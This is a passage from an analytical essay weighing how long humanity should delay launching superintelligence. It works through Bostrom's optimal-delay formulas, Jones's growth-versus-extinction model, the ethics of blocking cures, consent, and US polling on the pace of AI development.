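Most people who want a slowdown want time for safety research, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall while humanity waits. He calculates how many more years an average person can expect to live if the launch happens *t* years from now:

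*E*(*t*) = (1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *S* × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁

Here *S* is the chance of surviving until the launch, and *p* is the risk that remains by then. The first part of the formula is the time a person expects to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of reaching the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the years that follow. The best delay is the one that makes the total as large as possible:

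*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols mean:

- *t*\* is the best delay in years. It is zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.
- *p*₀ is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- *m*₀ is the share of people who die each year before the launch. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 0.025, to match the 40 years of remaining life.
- *m*₁ is the share who die each year after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
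- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. (In the earlier comparison, *r* was the total fall in risk.) If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × (0.025 + 0.105), or 0.0261, and the bottom is 0.0243. The fraction is 1.074, and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing that by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about eight months.

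If success brings 60 years of life instead of 1,400, *m*₁ is 1/60, the denominator shrinks to 0.0083, and the best delay is 10.8 years. A smaller gain in lifespan justifies a longer wait because people who die waiting miss less, while a catastrophe would still deprive people of the 40 years they already expect to live.

Cures would probably not reach patients on the day of the launch. But if death rates did not fall until ten years after a successful launch, the best delay would change little. It would rise from 8.1 to 9.0 months if people could then expect to live for 1,400 years, and from 10.8 to 12.5 years if they could expect to live for 60. The lag has so little effect because people who survive it still get nearly the whole benefit, and each year's delay in the launch still postpones the cures by a year. So although slow clinical trials are a strong objection to forecasts of quick cures,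 they matter much less to this model than whether AI could stop ageing.

With 1,400 years of life after success, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

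The longest delays are justified when the risk of catastrophe is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting isn't worthwhile, and if it succeeds quickly, a long wait isn't necessary.

### A death rate that is too high

The eight-month result seems to contradict the simple break-even calculation. In that example, a year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, from 20% to 18%, and 0.76% of the people alive die in the meantime. On those figures, waiting a full year looks clearly worthwhile, and so does waiting several more.

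The two calculations disagree because they use different death rates. With *m*₀ at 0.025, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, or about 205 million in the first year, more than three times as many as the UN estimates. Bostrom chose a constant rate that gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but few people die young, and most of the deaths that make up that average will happen decades from now. The formula gives everyone a yearly risk of 2.5%, which is about what a 70-year-old American faces.

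Putting the actual death rate of 0.0076 into the formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, which lowers the figure to around ten years. By then the risk would be about 7%. If the risk were only 5% today and fell by a tenth a year, launching immediately would still be best.

The correction doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends only on average lifespans, but it greatly weakens the claim that the living should usually want a short delay. It also shows how much the value of a delay varies with age. If waiting a year cut the risk from 20% to 18%, a 60-year-old American, who has about a 0.9% chance of dying within a year, would gain from the wait, but an 80-year-old, whose chance is about 6%, would not.

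### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds several complications, including a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years of life. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. This makes an extra thousand years of life much less valuable, but dying soon remains nearly as bad as before. The discount rate therefore lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to about 44%.

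The better life would be after a successful launch, the more people lose by waiting for it, which strengthens the case for launching sooner. But even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately if a short wait would greatly improve the chance of reaching it.

He also allows for risk aversion, because few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends at once. He assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, to a degree he takes from studies in health economics. On that assumption, someone offered double their remaining life would accept a risk of death of up to about 40%. People would still accept a high risk for 1,400 years of life, since without discounting the threshold falls only from 97% to about 93%.

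The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with the risk falling by a tenth each year:

| Model | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after success | none | 6.7 years |
| And moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These recommended delays still leave a large risk of dying in the launch. In the last row, that risk is about 18% if it starts at 20%, and 21% if it starts at 50%.

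All four rows also use the 2.5% death rate, so realistic death rates would lengthen the waits.

### A pause once the system exists

The comparison so far assumes that the risk falls at the same rate every year. But Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. Amodei similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be much use.

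In most of this version's scenarios, the risk falls at 5% or 10% a year until the system exists. It then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 16 months after the system exists, and later work achieves much less.

If such a system is five years away and the risk falls at the slower rate, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months if launching now would carry a 20% risk, 16 months for a 50% risk, and five years for a 95% risk. Bostrom sums up the strategy of building the system quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If humanity could choose how fast to build the system, the calculation would often favour building it sooner, so that the period of fastest safety progress starts earlier.

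The short pauses follow from the assumption that safety progress slows sharply after 16 months, and nobody has evidence for that figure. If researchers kept finding good ideas for five years, the best pause would be longer. Still, the general advice to save most of the waiting for the end seems sensible, and it fits Amodei's hope for an extra year or two better than it fits a long ban that begins now.

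Bostrom also considers a case where the initial risk is unknown but researchers can test for it. In his example the risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. When the system is five years away and safety progress is slow, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios they shorten the pause. These results support rules that tie a launch to evidence of safety over rules that set a fixed delay, provided the developer or regulator would stop a system that failed.

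### If medicine improves first

People could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if something else stopped them from dying. Bostrom gives the example of a world where people expect deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now, and most people alive today could still expect to see superintelligence launched.

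He also calculates the best pause if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as a system capable of superintelligence existed. If that system existed today and carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years with a 3% discount rate, and would be 14.9 years with a 1.5% rate. With a 20% risk, it would stay at 1.3 years at the 3% rate and would be 5.1 years at the 1.5% rate.

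People who want to slow AI development have a strong reason to support medical research. Better trials, cheap existing drugs and specialised scientific AI would save lives in the meantime, which would reduce the harm of waiting for safer superintelligence. If accelerationists cured ageing with existing AI, they would remove much of the reason to hurry.

Bostrom doubts that new treatments will lower death rates soon, since they need long trials and then time to spread around the world. He thinks AI systems close to superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates at first, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If death rates doubled, the best pause for a system that exists today with a 20% risk of catastrophe would fall from 16 months to about seven.

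### What the model leaves out

The calculations include only people alive now. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens, the possibility that the world is a simulation and the moral status of digital minds. He also treats the launch as a single event that somebody can schedule. But nobody controls the date, governments and companies want different things, and a badly designed pause could backfire.

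He therefore says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an introduction to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

Some of his choices make launching look less attractive than it might be. He assumes a catastrophe would kill everyone, although an AI that took control might leave some people alive. He also ignores more speculative ways to extend life, such as copying a mind onto a computer. But one commenter objected that he leaves out fates worse than death, an omission that makes launching look more attractive. If a failed launch could lead to permanent oppression or torture, a person might refuse the gamble even if it increased their life expectancy.

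### Jones and the value of growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. The society can stop using it at any time, which ends the risk and keeps consumption at the level it has reached.

Jones assumes that people at first value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. They should keep using the AI as long as this multiple is below 10, which is the growth rate the AI brings (10%) divided by its yearly risk of catastrophe (1%). As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further wealth, so the multiple rises, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

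How long the society runs the AI depends on how much people enjoy additional wealth. If doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are, the society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. Many economists find it more realistic to assume that the benefit of extra consumption falls faster and that wellbeing has an upper limit. Under that assumption, the society stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

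In the second version, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so it would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced mortality. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does, and they are also what a catastrophe would take away. If only average lifespan counted, a treatment that doubled everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50%.

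Jones's results therefore make the medical promises more important to the case for accepting a serious risk of extinction. Someone who is already fairly comfortable has little reason to take that risk for economic growth, but might have good reason to take it for a much longer life. A slowdown that held back new products but not new treatments would give up the less valuable part of what AI offers.

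His numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the yearly risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%, and that difference can change the answer abruptly. At 2%, growth divided by risk would be 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so the society shouldn't use the AI at all, even in the version where it runs the AI for 40 years at 1%.

The model also leaves out safety research, so the yearly risk never falls. The only question is when to stop, and a society gains nothing by waiting to start. This makes the model a poor guide to a pause intended to make AI safer. Bostrom mentions later work by Tom Houlden that adds safety progress and growth from sources other than AI. Jones's figure for the value of life may also not apply well to extinction, since economists usually estimate such values from small risks to individuals, such as the risks of a dangerous job.

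### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The online version of Bostrom's paper drew many critical comments, one of which asked why he had chosen a life expectancy of 1,400 years, since a million or a billion would have favoured an immediate launch in many more cases. He replied that the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and that his fuller models are less sensitive to it. He is right about the fuller models. With 3% discounting and a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion shortens the best delay only from 2.6 years to 2.4.

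Another reader reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. For people who would give up half, every delay in the basic table rose to at least 28 years.

Such a small sacrifice has this effect because the best date is barely better than dates several years away from it. In this example, waiting eight months instead of launching today adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The precise dates therefore mean little, and a modest concern for anything the model leaves out can outweigh the difference between them.

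The same reader noticed that one entry in the original table was wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the delay should be about 31 years, not 14.

The basic model does eventually recommend a launch, contrary to another objection, which was that someone told to wait three years might get the same answer a year later, and so on forever. The risk falls during the wait. If safety improves by a tenth each year, the formula favours launching once the risk is down to 18.6%, and repeating the calculation doesn't change that threshold. A government might still keep postponing the launch for political reasons.

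One commenter argued that the 97% threshold treats two very different choices as equal. Accepting a 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same average lifespan as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, and almost everyone would call the second choice monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said that the model covers only life expectancy and ignores how fairly a policy distributes the years. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people deliberately and allowing technology to advance. Even so, the objection shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide when a policy sacrifices most people so that a few can live much longer.

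Several readers complained that he compared superintelligence only with ordinary ageing and death. They wanted him to estimate the chance that other medical research would greatly extend life within 20 to 40 years. He includes scenarios in which death rates fall early, but gives no probability for them. He agreed that such medical progress would justify a longer wait, but said longevity research had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

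Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a longer wait but concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one, so the two may roughly cancel. The wish for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis that he postponed. This is a large omission, because many living people have that wish and a model of their interests ought to include it.

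Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, but a plausible one. The paper uses evidence about how people value extra years within a normal lifespan, which may reveal little about how they value extra centuries.

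Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for haste while leaving himself an excuse, since he can answer objections by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Kulveit likewise expected people to quote the paper as general support for speeding up, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. He said that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, but thought it might be one part of a more complete moral theory, and that it was useful to examine the parts separately. Philosophers often work this way, but Bostrom opens the paper by calling superintelligence "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" without limiting the comparison to that view.

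None of these objections settles how fast safety research can reduce the risk, which is the most important input to the models. Bostrom's tables cover rates from no progress to a 99% reduction in risk each year. Greenblatt's estimate that a five-year pause could halve the risk is equivalent to a reduction of about 13% a year. If the risk started at 20% and that pace continued, the basic formula with actual death rates would give a wait of about ten years. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, which is closer to what Barnett expects, the formula would give no wait.

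## Whether blocking a cure is like killing, and who may accept the risk

Two people can agree on every number in these calculations and still disagree about slowing AI. Both might accept that a one-year slowdown would lead to 62 million deaths and lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, which would save 82 million living people on average. One might oppose the slowdown because she thinks governments have no right to block a cure, while the other might support it because he thinks companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives.

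### The surgeon at gunpoint

Barnett thinks a legal slowdown would harm patients, which is worse than failing to help them. If someone held a surgeon at gunpoint and the patient died as a result, most people would say the gunman had harmed the patient. Barnett argues that a government does much the same thing when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. He contrasts this with a person who decides not to work on a cure.

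One of his critics replied that this assumes the cure endangers nobody else. Suppose gas is leaking into the operating theatre, and the surgeon's equipment might ignite it and kill everyone in the hospital. The gunman would then be protecting people, including the patient. Whether he was right to step in would depend on how likely the explosion was and whether anyone could fix the leak. Barnett's case depends largely on the risk being low, so the analogy will mostly persuade people who already think it is.

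People who want a slowdown still have duties to the patients waiting for cures. Anyone who stops an operation because of a gas leak needs good evidence of the leak, and should get it fixed and let the surgeon resume as soon as the room is safe. Similarly, a government that slows AI needs good evidence of the danger, and a ban with no safety research and no conditions for ending it would fail patients.

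Another critic argued that a cancer patient can sue a factory that released a carcinogen, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or an agency that refused to fund the work. The critic added that forcing the scientist to retire would wrong the scientist but not the patients, who have no right to discoveries nobody has made yet. The critic also thought that using the word "harm" here unfairly puts a heavier burden of proof on supporters of regulation, since people demand a better excuse for harming someone than for failing to help. Barnett replied that he didn't see why lawsuits mattered, because the patient is dead either way and society should try to prevent the death.

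Barnett is right that the deaths count whatever anyone calls them. But as the critic points out, the word also implies that the people who slow AI are responsible for those deaths in roughly the way an attacker would be.

### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing someone into a river seems worse than failing to pull them out, even if they drown in both cases. A law that delays a cure by slowing AI is hard to place on either side. The lawmakers didn't cause the disease that kills the patient, but they did more than stand by. In 1999 the philosopher Matthew Hanser argued for a third category, preventing people from being saved, which seems to fit better.

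How bad it is to prevent a rescue depends partly on who provided the help and whether it was already in place. In a 1993 paper, Jeff McMahan imagined someone jumping from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has set up. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die.

By this test, some slowdowns are closer to killing than others. A company that delays its own model, or a government that refuses to fund AI research, is withholding its own help, which is closer to letting people die. A law that took a working cancer drug out of pharmacies would be much more like the enemy pulling away the net. Limiting the size of future AI models is more serious than failing to help but a long way from killing, because it stops other people from making a net that might not work, for jumpers who mostly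 aren't in the air yet. Andreessen's comparison with murder also fits badly because murderers intend their victims to die.

The FDA already keeps unproven drugs off the market, and some patients die who would have lived if they had got them sooner. Few people regard its reviewers as killers, partly because the rules also protect patients from useless and dangerous drugs. Since 2018, US federal law has made an exception for people with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved options. They can ask a company for a drug that has passed phase 1, and they don't need the FDA's permission. This exception is reasonable because the patient takes nearly all the risk. It is a poor precedent for rushing to superintelligence, which would put everyone else at risk as well.

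The distinction between doing and allowing harm also applies to AI companies, and there it favours caution. If a company's AI killed people, the company would have done more than fail to save them, so a developer deciding whether to launch a dangerous system has to weigh a risk of killing people against a delay in saving them. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save should want the developer to wait longer than the expected number of deaths alone would justify.

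Lawmakers face a different choice, between blocking a cure and allowing a company to endanger the public. The distinction between causing harm and allowing it helps them less, though most people think protecting citizens from other people's dangerous projects is one of a government's basic jobs.

### People who don't exist yet

The answer can depend much more on whose lives count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist. Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians who also count future generations should put safety before speed.

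Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows how much counting future people raises the expected death toll. If a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll among people alive today is 8,000. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth, a number he takes from Bostrom, raises the toll to 10 billion, more than today's world population.

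But Häggström also points out that taking this calculation literally would rule out almost any everyday activity. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates include people who settle other galaxies or live as digital minds. With those estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ produces an average toll in the trillions, and crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

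Barnett rejects any moral theory in which the living barely count, and also has a more unusual objection to the 2003 argument, which relies on human extinction destroying the value of the long-term future. If an asteroid killed everyone, no civilisation would follow, but if AIs killed everyone, they might go on to build their own, and their lives might be worth as much as human lives. Human extinction would still be a disaster for the people who died, but it wouldn't necessarily destroy the value of the long-term future. Barnett compares it to one generation dying and the next taking over, and suspects that people who see a huge difference care about the human species more than about its members.

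Barnett supports this with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone alive gets two brutal years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first, even though it ends the human species.

He is probably right, but this shows only that people care more about avoiding misery than about preserving the species. To find out whether they care about the species at all, he would have to give people alive today the same 100 good years in both futures and vary only who comes afterwards. Many would surely want it to be their descendants.

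Barnett's critics also argued that nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious or have preferences that matter morally. Barnett replied that, given the same uncertainty, an AI civilisation could turn out to be more valuable than a human one. That is fair, but if the replacement could be worth anything from nothing to more than humanity, it seems sensible to find out more before allowing a change that nobody can undo.

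Another critic argued that people share far more values with the next generation than they probably will with AIs, because children inherit their parents' genes and grow up in their culture. He said people have obligations to the next generation and no right to trade away its influence to AI systems. He thought obligations to very distant generations were much weaker, which avoids most of the problems with counting astronomical numbers of future people.

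People can also give future generations some weight without letting their interests alone settle the question. If only people alive today count, a one-year delay that leads to 62 million deaths breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. If losing all future generations is as bad as losing everyone alive today, that threshold falls to 0.38 points. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 0.07 points. Any such weight is somewhat arbitrary, but it is probably closer to what most people believe than a weight of zero or 10²³.

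Häggström has come to think of future generations as "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He believes AI could kill everyone by 2030, and if so, the interests of the living are reason enough to be careful. This is a good reply to the suggestion that only people preoccupied with the far future would want a slowdown, but it relies on a high estimate of the risk. If the risk were 0.5% and AI would prevent every death, concern for the living wouldn't justify waiting a year, though even a modest concern for later generations might.

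### The old, the young and the worst off

Faster AI development suits the old and sick better than the healthy young. A man in his mid-twenties told Barnett that slowing AI was a great deal from his own point of view, because he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. Barnett answered that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, which is close to Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him within 20 years. He also asked whether the man had any elderly relatives he cared about.

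The 4.3% overstates what cures could do for someone that age, because many deaths among young men are from accidents, overdoses or suicide. The man later had an AI system estimate his own risk, and it gave 1.5–3% over 20 years, with only 0.5–1% from chronic illness.

Bostrom argues that an earlier launch is favoured if society treats a benefit to someone badly off as worth more than an equal benefit to someone doing well, as many people who design public policy do. People who are poor, ill or close to death lose less if a launch goes wrong and gain more if it succeeds, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds.

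Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so they have less time to wait for a cure. That strengthens his argument only if they would get the new treatments, and most people with hepatitis C still hadn't received the cure nine years after its approval.

It is also unclear how age should affect who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four answers:

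| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived fewer years so far | The young | Pushes it later |
| Having a shorter life in total | In rich countries, people now aged around 80 most of all | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70 | People who haven't reached 70 | Much later |

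He rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. If anything, the 20-year-old's claim might be stronger, since he has less time left.

The last answer is the most serious challenge to Bostrom's conclusion. He calls it the "full cup" view, on which a life is full at about 70 and more years add little. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which holds that everyone deserves a normal lifespan and that people who would otherwise miss out should have priority. On the full cup view, a treatment for ageing is worth much less, and a catastrophe mainly harms those who haven't yet had their 70 years.

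Bostrom thinks this view appeals to people because old age today often means pain, loneliness and lost abilities. If medicine restored an 80-year-old's health and her friends expected to live on too, it would be odd to say that more life was worth little to her. He cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 or over were asked how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

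The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it counts somewhat against his comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery. Patients who refuse to give up more than a month of a year for excellent health might also refuse a 20% chance of dying soon in return for a cure. The two choices differ, though, because superintelligence might offer many more years as well as better health, and the study covered only health.

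The argument for the worst off also depends on which scenario we use to identify them. Bostrom considers how people would fare if nobody launched superintelligence, and in that case an 80-year-old is usually worse off than a healthy 10-year-old. But if a launch goes wrong and kills them both, the 10-year-old has had a much shorter life. Someone who wants to avoid the worst individual outcomes could therefore give extra weight to the worst off and still favour waiting.

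### Consent

No individual can refuse superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse risky surgery. Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who is stopped at an opening bridge and offers to jump the gap with a family in the car. This would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

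The jump in the taxi case saves only five minutes, and Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than that. A dying passenger on the way to hospital might want the driver to jump, but it would still be wrong to do so without asking the other passengers.

In medicine, informed consent means that patients can refuse a treatment after learning what it involves. Häggström admits that this doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, nobody could build anything with wide effects, so most technological progress would stop, but without a veto some people will bear a risk they never accepted. The closest comparison he finds in the literature is geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate), which raises the same problem.

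Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he wanted elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he said it was reasonable to ask for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He accused Bostrom of "a shockingly elitist mindset" for not mentioning consent at all.

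He also warns against applying a fixed risk limit to each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström points out that if each company accepted a 2% risk for every new model, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival falls below half at the 35th release. They may not be independent, since surviving one model is some evidence that a similar one is safe. But Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so a company that took a 2% risk on one model would already have reached his limit.

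An accelerationist can reply that a slowdown also lacks consent. A law that delays a cure applies to patients who would gladly take the risk, and they can't opt out any more than their neighbours could opt out of a catastrophe. If 80% of people voted to wait, the other 20% would include many of those who would die waiting. Majority rule protects the sick poorly, because most voters are fairly healthy.

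This reply shows that neither policy can have everyone's agreement, but not that the two are equally hard to justify. People usually expect whoever creates a new danger to ask permission first, and don't expect everyone else to need permission to refuse. A slowdown also leaves later voters free to change their minds, though too late for patients who died in the meantime. But the usual rule about asking permission assumes that the present situation is tolerable, and for a dying patient it isn't. A majority that chose to wait would therefore owe dying patients something, such as more money for medical research and easier access to experimental drugs.

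The larger difficulty with Häggström's proposal is practical, because no institution can hold a vote of the whole world and billions of people live under governments that don't allow free elections. A treaty between elected and unelected governments would be a poor substitute for majority consent, but it would involve far more people than a decision by one company's board. Even where people can vote, they may have little confidence in the choices on offer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans trust neither main party to handle AI well, more than trust either one.

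### What surveys have asked

In the same survey, the research centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 about the pace of AI development in the United States. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both thought it was too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

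According to Coinlive, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 48% put curing cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three uses for AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to steer the technology, and 71% wanted the government involved in overseeing it. The survey gives some support for making cures a priority, but very little for letting AI companies decide alone how much risk to take.

Of these surveys, a poll described in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) came closest to addressing the trade-off. In it, 77% said companies should take their time over AI and avoid early mistakes, "even if that delays breakthroughs". The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if they made mistakes. The article gives no sample size.

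The oldest generation in the results was the most in favor of going slowly. Among baby boomers, then aged about 60 to 79, 91% preferred it, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of the younger Generation Z. If people had considered only their own medical interests, the oldest should have been the most impatient. Bostrom's possible explanations include that old people may care about their grandchildren, or may think AI is riskier than younger people do. They may also not have been thinking of cures, because a "breakthrough" could also mean something like a better phone.

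The Future of Life Institute found even stronger support for caution in a survey it published in October 2025. It reported that 73% of Americans favoured slow, heavily regulated development, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and "proven safe" is easy to agree with when the question doesn't mention anything people would have to give up.

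No representative survey seems to have asked people to choose between a stated delay in cures and a stated fall in the risk of extinction. A useful question would give numbers for both, such as "Would you wait five more years for a cancer cure if that lowered the risk of human extinction from 10% to 5%?" The survey would also need to include enough seriously ill people to report their answers separately, since they would bear most of the harm from waiting. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because people find small probabilities hard to judge and few have thought about this choice.
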